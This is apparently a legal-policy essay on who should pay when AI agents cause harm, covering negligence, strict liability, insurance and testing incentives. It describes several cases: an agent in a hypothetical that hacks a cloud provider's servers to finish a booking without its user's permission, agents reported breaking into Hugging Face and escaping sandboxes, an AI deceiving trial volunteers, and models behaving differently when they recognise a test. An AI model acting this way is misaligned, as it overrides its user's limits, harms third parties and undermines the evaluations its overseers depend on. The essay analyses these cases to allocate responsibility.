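British law is narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but according to Freshfields, the UK Taskforce thinks it will apply to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. A patient could probably use the Act if injured by a surgical robot, but probably not if injured by a cloud-based purchasing agent. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the rules should cover software. Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a kidney patient in Belfast may gain a product liability claim that a patient in Birmingham lacks. The Taskforce's position is that without proof of fault, "the risk of harm lies where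 it falls", so the Birmingham patient would bear the loss.

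## Strict liability for harm that nobody could foresee

The kidney patient may receive no compensation if nobody was negligent. Suppose the model developer tested the agent thoroughly, the system builder required approval for any change to medical supplies, and the clinic checked its stock every week. If the agent still cut off the supply of tubing in a way that no test had shown, the patient would bear the loss.

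Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. Harm can fall outside negligence either because nobody could have foreseen it or because everyone foresaw it and reasonable care could not prevent it. Existing strict liability mostly helps when people could foresee the danger, and even the European Union's new product liability directive contains a development-risk defence.

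### The Singapore hypothetical

The IMDA group applied negligence and strict liability to a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal AI agent, made by Company Y, that operates a web browser for her. A cloud company, Z, stores a document containing her name, phone number and card details. With every task, she tells the agent to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

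At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The attack causes Z more downtime and makes other customers' files public. Thieves use the files to steal some of those customers' identities. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would have consulted Alice about such a serious step, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Z and its customers would struggle with a negligence claim. Singapore's courts require a close and direct relationship between the parties, called proximity, before they recognise a duty of care. The group doubted that Company Y had such a relationship with Z or with strangers whose files Z stored.

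It was also hard to say who had been careless. The browser tool worked correctly. Alice had told the agent to check with her, and the group questioned whether an ordinary user should have to watch an agent constantly. Company Y and the model developer might be at fault if they had tested badly or left out safeguards, but the group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

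The loss might also be too remote, since hacking a cloud company is a surprising escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so such behavior was foreseeable. The group thought foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the type of harm was defined more narrowly. That seems right, because knowing only that agents do unexpected things gives a company little to act on.

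The group considered a version of strict liability under which Z could claim its whole loss from any one of several firms, such as Company Y or the model developer. That firm would then have to recover the other firms' shares from them, as with joint and several liability.

| Question | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| What must Z prove? | A duty, carelessness, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm | That the agent caused the loss, or in some versions that a defect did |
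| Who bears the loss if everyone was careful? | Z | The firms in the defined group |
| When do the firms argue about their shares? | Before Z gets any money | After Z gets its money |

The firms would still need the same complicated technical evidence to divide the cost among themselves. The group considered naming one firm to pay first, based on its wealth or its closeness to the claimant, but expected that choosing the firm would also be difficult.

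Members disagreed about whether firms should be strictly liable for harm that nobody could foresee. Supporters thought strict liability would compensate victims and encourage firms to sell agents with narrower uses and better safeguards. Opponents objected that it would treat firms that invested in safety the same as firms that didn't. Others replied that even a careful firm had chosen to release an agent it knew was unpredictable.

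They discussed compromises such as covering only high-risk uses or sales to consumers, capping damages, and limiting how far liability could extend. A "one-hop" limit would presumably cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but might exclude the customers whose identities thieves later stole.

The group finished its discussions in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get something useful for a task, which is much the same reason Alice's agent broke into Z. A court would now probably find this kind of harm foreseeable. Z's main problem would then be that the firms had been careful, a problem traditional strict liability can sometimes solve.

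### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability on people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies only if it is not in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A blasting company can foresee that explosions will throw rocks, even if it may be unable to predict where a particular rock will land.

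Claimants therefore need evidence of foresight here too. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprinted article by the business law professor Deven Desai, argues that AI probably qualifies as abnormally dangerous. He has in mind a company that loses control of software it was supposed to keep in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. He thinks the industry's admissions would strengthen such a case, and cites the risks Anthropic described when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Those admissions help because they show the company foresaw the danger.

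The requirement that reasonable care cannot remove the risk is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because careful maintenance and handling of the car would have prevented the leak. A laboratory whose agents escaped during a hacking test could make a similar argument. If the claimant says the laboratory should have disconnected the test from the internet, that is a reason to sue in negligence rather than in strict liability.

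Desai recognises that common usage is an obstacle, but thinks lawyers could overcome it for "rogue AI" that most people cannot get. His argument suits an unreleased model in a hacking test better than a purchasing agent that thousands of businesses use. An activity can also be in common usage even if few companies provide it. According to the Restatement's comments, the supply of electricity is in common usage because most buildings have it, even though one company may run all the wires.

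Strict liability also has a limit that resembles proximate cause. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother minks on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. Washington's Supreme Court held that the blasting company was not strictly liable, because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. If a court treated hacking tests as abnormally dangerous because agents might break into computers, strict liability would probably not cover harm from an agent's false tip to the police.

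Section 20 covers only physical harm, which includes damage to property, so it would not cover Z's lost business or the money stolen from its customers.

### Liability for animals

AI agents can be compared to animals, which also act without instructions and in ways their owners can't fully predict. An owner's liability depends on the kind of animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

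For dogs, horses and other domestic animals, strict liability usually depends on whether the keeper knew about a dangerous tendency. American courts generally also count a tendency the keeper had reason to know about. Under such a rule, if the linen complaint told the system builder that its agent cancelled supply contracts without asking, the builder would be liable the next time this tendency hurt someone, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution in between. If no such incident had come to the builder's attention, the rule would not help the kidney patient.

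England's Animals Act 1971 also covers tendencies that appear only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), three horses took fright, broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Their keepers had fenced the field properly, and nobody found out what had scared the horses. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the keepers were liable because they knew that horses can behave this way when they panic.

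An agent that behaves well until a deadline approaches is similar to the horses. A developer that knows its model skips requests for confirmation under time pressure has the knowledge that made the horses' keepers liable, even if nobody can say what triggered the failure on a particular night. These rules apply only to animals, so extending them to software would probably take legislation. A legislature would also have to decide which systems to treat like elephants. It could reasonably include a model with its hacking safeguards removed, but not a program that orders dialysis tubing.

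### Cambridge Water and the escape of dangerous things

The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* seemed less dependent on foresight until the House of Lords decided *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* in 1994. Workers at a tannery had regularly spilled small amounts of a solvent until 1976. The solvent seeped through the concrete floor into the groundwater and reached a borehole 1.3 miles away that supplied drinking water. The water company had to find another source, which cost about £1 million.

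The House of Lords held that a defendant is liable under *Rylands* only if the kind of damage was foreseeable. A defendant who took every reasonable precaution to stop the escape can still be liable. The tannery won because a reasonable supervisor at the time might have worried about somebody inhaling fumes from a large spill, but not about polluting a distant borehole.

A court could usefully apply this distinction to AI laboratories by asking whether a laboratory could have foreseen what its agents might do on the internet, but not whether it could have foreseen how they would get there. A previously unknown weakness in OpenAI's isolated environment would then be no excuse if OpenAI should have realised that escaped agents might attack other companies. But if the agents had caused a kind of harm that no reasonable laboratory had considered, OpenAI would not be liable under *Cambridge Water*,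 just as the tannery was not.

English judges are unlikely to extend the rule this far. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and some of the judges said that it does not cover personal injury. The kidney patient therefore could not rely on it. Singapore's courts are somewhat more open to the rule and have applied it to "hot works" such as welding, but an agent that leaves through a network connection is still very different from a fire that spreads next door.

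### Weil's proposals

Weil would hold developers strictly liable for harm that arises from the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, such as a powerful system pursuing goals its developer did not intend. He argues that training and deploying these systems should count as an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil would consider a stricter standard for foundation models than for narrow ones, such as a model that only diagnoses diseases.

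His main complaint about negligence is that juries consider particular precautions, and will rarely decide that a developer should have waited two years to release a system that nobody yet knew how to make safe. Under strict liability, a developer deciding when to release a system has to consider the whole expected cost of harm, including harm that reasonable precautions would not prevent.

This reasoning fails if the harm is too large for anyone to pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes a $10 trillion catastrophe can lose at most $500 billion, and after a bad enough catastrophe there may be no court left to hear the claim. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He would therefore charge developers for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same kind of danger.

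He gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The developer can afford to compensate the victims. But the system has shown that it will mistreat people to reach a goal, and a system with the same flaw that was more capable or waited longer to act might have done far worse.

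The punitive damages would depend on how much uninsurable risk the developer took when it trained and released the system. Take some invented figures. A reasonable developer would have put the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000, so the expected harm is:

1/100,000 × $10,000,000,000,000 = $100,000,000

Suppose the same flaw is likely to cause ten smaller incidents like the clinical trial, all equally informative about the larger danger. Each should then carry a tenth of that amount:

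$100,000,000 ÷ 10 = $10,000,000

If the trial's victims lost $2 million, the developer would pay them that sum plus $10 million in punitive damages. Over all ten incidents it could expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil would assign more of the total to incidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If the system also misreads dosage tables, for example, fixing that error would not help stop a system from deceiving people, so a patient harmed by a misread table would receive ordinary compensation and no punitive damages of this kind.

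The obvious weakness is that the probability is hard to estimate. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another at one in a million, their estimates imply awards of $10 million and $1 million for each incident, and there are no past catastrophes to show who is right. The calculation also requires some foresight, because nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined.

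Another difficulty is that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would award them against developers that had taken reasonable care. A statute could change that, but it could not remove the constitutional limits on the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The clinical trial award is only five times the compensation, but if the victims had lost $100,000, the same award would be a hundred times their loss.

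In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, but the damages Weil proposes reflect a danger to nearly everyone. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) offers him some support. The Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. But those losses would have fallen mostly on the defendant's intended victim, so a developer would have a respectable constitutional defence.

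### The CLAIM Act and similar bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more direct change on 7 October 2026, when she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release from Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care. It would mainly help third parties like Z and the kidney patient, since *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for them to sue developers.

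Weil thinks a law like this would fill a gap. In a comment that Stanciuc quotes, he warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Trump administration, by contrast, prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose on AI developers.

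Legislators release a discussion draft to get comments before they introduce a bill. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so Trahan will almost certainly need the next Congress to act.

Removing the need to prove carelessness would not automatically remove the need to prove proximate cause. A developer might still argue that it isn't liable because the kind of harm its agent caused was unforeseeable. If Congress wants strict liability to cover such harm, it should say so expressly.

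A model bill for state legislatures comes closer to doing this. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would classify frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity when it leads to catastrophe. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that a model "acted unexpectedly", according to the group's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Victims would not have to prove a defect. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would presumably not help a single patient in intensive care.

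A Rhode Island bill, S0358, would make developers liable when an AI injures someone other than its user in a way that would be negligent or intentional if a human had done it, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, which described the bill while it was pending in a Senate committee. If an AI purchasing agent left a clinic without dialysis tubing, an injured patient could have a claim against even a careful developer, because a human clerk who did the same would be negligent. The bill would do less about harm that nobody could foresee, because a human who could not have foreseen the injury would not have been negligent.

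### Objections and replies

The IMDA group worried that strict liability for agents would have no natural limit. Blasting damages whatever is close to the explosion, but one agent might affect thousands of businesses through systems its developer has never heard of. Firms might stay out of some markets. A damages cap would reduce this problem at the expense of the worst-affected victims. If an agent caused $80 million of harm and the cap was $50 million, the victims would bear the remaining $30 million.

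A better limit would be to apply strict liability only to physical injury at first. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities already covers only physical harm, and victims of bodily injury are usually less able to protect themselves in advance than businesses that lose money. This limit would help the kidney patient but not Z.

Strict liability for developers could also make users careless. If Company Y always had to pay, Alice would have less reason to tell her agent to ask permission. But a legislature can hold the developer strictly liable to victims and still let the developer recover part of the damages from a careless user. Under section 25 of the Restatement (Third), a claimant's carelessness also reduces what the claimant can recover for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity.

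Pearson (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that end users should be shielded from negligence claims because AI models are so complicated and unpredictable. This is persuasive for Alice, who did what anyone could reasonably ask, but less so for someone who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based solely on GPT-5's analysis of the symptoms. He suggests that users should be more accountable the better they can understand the risk, which would distinguish the doctor from Alice fairly well.

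Open models raise a harder problem. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) considers who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The model's developer may have earned nothing from that business and cannot monitor the agent or switch it off. Strict liability for everything people build with an open model might end open releases, including many that do more good than harm.

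Small firms have a similar complaint, because a single large judgment could bankrupt them. The Future of Life Institute avoids this by exempting startups, university researchers, deployers and users. But someone injured by a startup's agent needs compensation as much as someone injured by OpenAI's or Google's. For ordinary injuries, compulsory insurance may be fairer than an exemption, if insurers are willing to sell it.

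Strict liability could also deprive people of useful systems, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence. Herbosch adds that early versions of a technology can lead to later improvements that today's customers won't pay for. He thinks there is a strong case for society to bear part of the risk, which could mean public subsidies or a compensation fund. Either would be fairer than negligence in the residual case, because negligence leaves a few injured people to bear the whole loss from a technology that benefits everyone else.

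Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would remove the difficulty of proving breach, which is one of the main practical reasons for strict liability. But it would not change the outcome in the residual case, because a developer that persuades the jury it was careful would still win. Ramakrishnan also does not think better liability rules would be enough, and he calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models.

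Of the firms involved, Herbosch would make the developer pay in most cases, because it can usually prevent harm most cheaply through its choices about training data, design and safeguards. He would even treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for the resulting harm. The developer's ability to prevent harm is a good reason to make it pay when better training would have helped, but a weaker one in the residual case, where no firm could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

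Other factors then have to determine which firm pays. The IMDA group suggested comparing each firm's share of the risk with its share of the benefits, and considering their insurance. On both grounds, the system builder is usually the most sensible firm to pay the victim first. It chose to sell an agent for a particular purpose, it can add the expected cost to its price, and its contract with the model developer can divide the loss between them. If the builder sold its purchasing system to 10,000 clinics and expected one unforeseeable injury a year costing $2 million, it would have to charge each clinic an extra $200 a year, whereas under negligence the injured patient would bear the whole $2 million.

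## Whether liability leads firms to test more before deployment

The kidney patient would rather have had the tubing than the damages. Liability could have protected the patient if it had led the system builder to test what its agent does when a contract is about to lapse. Whether the builder would run that test depends largely on how much it expected to pay if it didn't.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how liability affects companies' decisions to learn about their risks. According to the summary of his results by Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability leads companies to learn as much as they should, but negligence may not, depending on the details of the rule.

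Suppose a company is about to release a purchasing agent for hospitals. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $5 million repair would remove it. If the company tests, its expected spending is:

$2,000,000 + 10% × $5,000,000 = $2,500,000

Testing avoids expected harm of:

10% × $50,000,000 = $5,000,000

The test is worth running because it costs half as much as the harm it prevents. But the company will compare the cost of testing with its own expected liability, which depends on the liability rule.

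| Rule | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it doesn't | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.5 million | $5 million | Tests |
| Negligence, based on what it actually knew | $2.5 million | Nothing | Doesn't test |
| Negligence, based on what it should have known | $2.5 million | $5 million | Tests |
| Strict liability, but it has only $15 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Doesn't test |

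Under the actual-knowledge rule, a company that finds a serious flaw in its agent must repair it before release, because knowingly releasing the agent with that flaw would be careless, but a company that never looks for flaws has no such duty. Courts try to avoid this result through constructive notice, which treats a company as knowing what it should have discovered.

The company in the last row can lose no more than the $15 million it owns. A 10% chance of losing that amount costs it $1.5 million on average, so taking the risk is cheaper than testing. Testing would be cheaper only if the company had at least $25 million in assets.

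The table also assumes that victims win whenever they should. If they have only a 40% chance of proving that a reasonable company would have run the test and found the flaw, the company's expected liability in the third row falls from $5 million to $2 million, and it no longer tests. Herbosch similarly argues that AI companies may skip a safety measure if they expect the resulting claims to cost less than the measure, and that the difficulty of proving negligence and causation makes this more likely.

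A company can skip an imperfect test even more easily. Suppose a cheaper test costs $1 million and would catch the flaw 40% of the time. Including repairs, it costs $1.2 million on average and avoids $2 million of harm, so it is worth running. But if the company skips it, victims can't show that it would probably have prevented the harm, because it would have missed the flaw 60% of the time.

Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice law. A doctor who fails to give proper treatment pays the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that the treatment would have prevented it. Under this rule, the company would owe 40% of $50 million, or $20 million, if the flaw caused harm. Its expected liability for skipping the test would be $2 million, so it would run the test. The House of Lords refused to apply the rule to a personal injury in *Gregg v Scott* (2005),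 so the proposal has better prospects in the American states that already accept the rule.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

People who sue a company in the United States can demand its internal documents, including test results. In the Pinto litigation, the victims' lawyers used Ford's own crash tests as evidence against it. A company that finds a problem it can't cheaply fix may therefore be worse off than one that never tested for it.

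Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts had made it rational for chemical manufacturers not to research whether their products were toxic. A person who developed cancer decades after using a product could not win a lawsuit without scientific research linking the two. The manufacturer was usually in the best position to do that research, but any danger it found would become evidence for the victims. If it did no research, it had what Wagner called "immunity for ignorance", because victims and government laboratories seldom did the work themselves. Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the liability rules.

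Wagner also criticised Shavell's conclusion about strict liability, because victims must prove what caused their injuries even when they don't have to prove carelessness. If the hospital agent's victims had only a 20% chance of proving that the agent had harmed them, a company that hadn't tested the agent would pay $1 million on average under strict liability. It would then save $1.5 million by not testing.

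Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear long afterwards and have many possible causes, so it applies to some agents much better than to others. It fits poorly when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, because everyone soon knows what happened. But suppose an agent schedules hospital scans and, over two years, gives slightly later dates to patients who are slow to answer messages. Some of them die of cancers that an earlier scan would have caught. No single family could easily connect a death to the agent, and the pattern might be visible only to someone who analysed the developer's or hospital's records. A developer worried about lawsuits would have a reason not to do that analysis.

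Jurors may punish a company for not knowing its product's risks. In a Texas case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the jury awarded a family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, although the evidence that the drug caused birth defects was weak. Wagner cites a survey of the jurors, who had spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. But the Texas Supreme Court ruled against the family in 1997 because the evidence of causation was inadequate, so a company with good lawyers might reasonably expect to win such a case in the end.

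Wagner proposed presuming causation in the victim's favor if the manufacturer had not done minimal tests, and giving the manufacturer immunity if it had tested comprehensively and found the product safe. Manufacturers would have had five to ten years to prepare. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) argues more generally that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

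### How disclosure rules affect testing

Requiring companies to publish their test results can reduce testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed why in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, using a model in which customers buy less of a product they believe to be dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result stays silent. Customers suspect silent companies, but can't tell which are hiding a bad result and which never tested.

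The table uses invented profits for a company that sells purchasing agents to clinics and thinks good and bad results equally likely.

| | Profit if it must publish | Profit if it may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, good result | $14 million | $14 million |
| Tests, bad result | $7 million | $9 million |
| Doesn't test | $10 million | $9 million |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

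A $2 million test is worthwhile for this company only if it can keep a bad result secret. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure may be better for society, because a mandate gives customers more of what companies know but gives companies less reason to learn it.

The same conclusion holds under negligence, on the assumption that companies take reasonable care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in the basic model. Customers know the company will compensate them for any harm, so they don't need to know how likely it is. If customers can also take precautions, a strictly liable company has a reason to tell them even bad news, since a warned customer is less likely to get hurt.

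The model applies less well to the kidney patient, who didn't buy anything and can't respond to published results. The clinic could respond by choosing a different product or requiring approval for cancellations, but only if someone there can understand the results. A disclosure rule therefore has to protect outsiders mainly through customers, insurers and regulators.

### Evidence from other industries

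Economic models of liability predict what a company would do if it cared only about money and could estimate its risks. The results from studies of real companies are more mixed, partly because patents and research spending are easier to measure than safety testing.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more spending on product research, and very high costs with less. For the average company in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. This is consistent with companies investing in safer designs to avoid claims, but research budgets also fund work unrelated to safety.

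*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in liability risk for firms that supplied plastics for medical implants. Around 1990, problems with jaw and breast implants led patients to sue the suppliers as well as the manufacturers. DuPont, whose material accounted for a tiny part of an implant's price, won most of its cases but spent heavily on them. Several large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

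Galasso and Luo compared patents for other implants, such as heart valves, with patents for medical devices that don't stay in the body. After 1990, patents for implants fell by about 36% relative to the comparison group. Patents in plastics, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from these claims.

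A model developer is in some ways like DuPont. It sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, and medical customers may provide a small share of its revenue. If each of those customers might expose it to a large lawsuit, the developer could forbid medical uses rather than test its model for them. Patients would then lose any help the agents would have given them.

But unlike DuPont, the developer can watch how customers use its model, withdraw access from a careless builder, and improve the model for everyone after one customer finds a problem. The study also measured inventions rather than injuries or tests, so it can't show whether the missing implants would have been safe. It is better evidence about where liability should fall in a supply chain than about whether liability leads to testing.

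*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. Lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all, because claimants might later obtain the documents. The companies still investigated, but their engineers could learn less from the findings. An AI developer could easily respond to litigation in the same way, by running a test and keeping the result out of its records.

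Changes that companies make after an accident are harder to interpret. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had settled with the victim's family, but Arizona had also suspended its testing and federal investigators were examining the crash, so the effect of liability cannot be separated from these other pressures. It is similarly hard to tell how much liability leads AI companies to test. Anthropic published detailed tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when American courts had decided very little about liability for agents, so reputation, customers' demands and the staff's own concern about safety must explain some of this testing.

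### Rane's presumptions

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will go wrong, because it can sound like a person without thinking like one. The developer could learn much more by studying the system, but has little incentive to investigate thoroughly or publish what it finds. If liability depends only on what was foreseeable at the time, the developer benefits from having made too little effort to foresee problems.

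Rane proposes that courts presume that an AI system's behaviour is less predictable than a person's, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers and deployers could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how the system behaves and independent expert tests on a representative sample of its real uses. Outsiders would need access to the data and code behind the tests, under confidentiality if necessary. A new use would require another review, so tests of an agent that orders office supplies would not justify letting it order dialysis tubing.

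The presumption of unpredictability needs careful wording, because a developer could use it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But Rane plainly means that a developer should expect surprises and look for them. The other presumption is very broad. Hospitals already use AI for decisions that can seriously harm people, and for some of these decisions the alternative is an overworked doctor who also makes mistakes. A court should compare the tested system with that alternative.

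Rane also writes, incorrectly, that the main developers of closed models publish no tests of how their systems might go wrong. Several publish such tests in long system cards. A weaker form of her argument still holds, because the developers choose most of these tests, and a customer often can't tell how closely the tests resemble the customer's own work.

### Thorough tests and convenient tests

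A defence based on testing can lead developers to choose a less effective test. Suppose a statute gives the hospital agent's developer complete immunity, often called a safe harbour, if it runs a recognised safety test that costs $200,000 and never finds the flaw. Even under strict liability, the developer will choose this test over the $2 million one, because it reduces the developer's expected cost from $2.5 million to $200,000. The patients still face $5 million of expected harm.

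Rane's requirement of a representative sample would not fully solve this, because a sample of ordinary tasks will usually miss a rare disaster. Rane suggests that courts ask who supplied the test data and whether anyone suppressed unfavorable results. Courts should also ask which dangerous situations the testers tried.

Official tests can also be too narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Companies may also design products to pass these tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A language model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, even if nobody designed it to, so a good evaluation needs to be hard for the model to recognise.

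The tester's independence matters at least as much as the test. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Testing AI requires more judgment than measuring pollution, so developers that pick their own testers could influence the results in more ways.

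Passing a test should therefore give a developer a limited benefit rather than immunity. A developer that passed a demanding independent test could be exempt from punitive damages, or the claimant could lose the benefit of a presumption. The claimant should still be able to argue that the test left out an obvious danger. This would protect developers less than Wagner's immunity, but it would also make superficial tests less useful to them.

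### Insurance and contracts

Compulsory insurance could change the decision of the company with only $15 million. Suppose the law required it to carry $50 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the company would pay $5 million to insure an untested agent. If it tested the agent and repaired any flaw, the premium would fall close to zero, and the company's total expected cost would be $2.5 million. It would therefore test, provided the insurer could tell whether the agent had been tested and repaired.

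Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, with premiums that reflect safety standards and certification. They acknowledge that insurers will need new methods to estimate these risks, and that some catastrophes may be too large to insure. An insurer with no history of similar agents might charge every company the same premium, in which case testing would not save a company any money.

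A company that can buy insurance may prefer not to test its agent, even when testing is free. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that a company that learns about its own risk may discover that it faces a large expense. Suppose the hospital agent's flaw would cost $40 million to repair instead of $5 million. With a free test, the company would have a 10% chance of a $40 million bill, for an average cost of $4 million. Insurance without a test would cost $5 million for certain. A small company that could not survive a $40 million bill might prefer the insurance, even though testing costs less on average.

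Insurance can also protect decision-makers almost completely from paying damages themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had personally paid damages or settlements. Insurers counteract this protection by raising premiums after claims, but that works better for frequent small accidents than for a single disaster.

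Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. An exclusion gives a company worth $100 billion more reason to test, because the company has to pay for any harm itself. But a startup with $15 million has no more to lose than before, and its victims lose their best chance of compensation.

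Contracts can weaken the incentive in a similar way. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year, as the dispute between Delta and CrowdStrike illustrates. If the hospital agent's developer makes hospitals responsible for 60% of any loss, its own expected liability falls from $5 million to $2 million, and spending $2.5 million on testing no longer looks worthwhile. A large hospital group might insist on seeing test results before agreeing to such a term, but a small clinic probably wouldn't know what to ask for.

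Injured patients can still sue the developer, but if the developer can then recover the money from the clinic, much of the cost falls on a business that could not have run the test. A legislature could make contract terms that allow this recovery unenforceable for injuries that reasonable testing by the developer would have prevented.

### Lawsuits instead of safety rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies should be liable for what they build and warned it against exempting them, according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." David Sacks likewise argued that safety was up to the developers, while dismissing the fears about AI as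 "a panic", in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Bessent is right about exemptions, because a developer that could not be sued would be like the company with nothing to lose. Liability also has advantages over detailed rules. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and the threat of damages leaves them free to find the cheapest way to prevent harm. Liability also adjusts to the size of the danger. If Sacks is right that people exaggerate the risks, liability will cost careful developers little because they will rarely have to pay damages.

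The administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. That approach depends on developers expecting to pay for the harm they cause, but under existing law many won't pay. Victims may be unable to prove negligence or causation, their losses may be purely financial, or the developer may be unable to pay. Courts are also slow. A developer that releases a new model every few months could replace a model several times before a jury decided whether it was safe.

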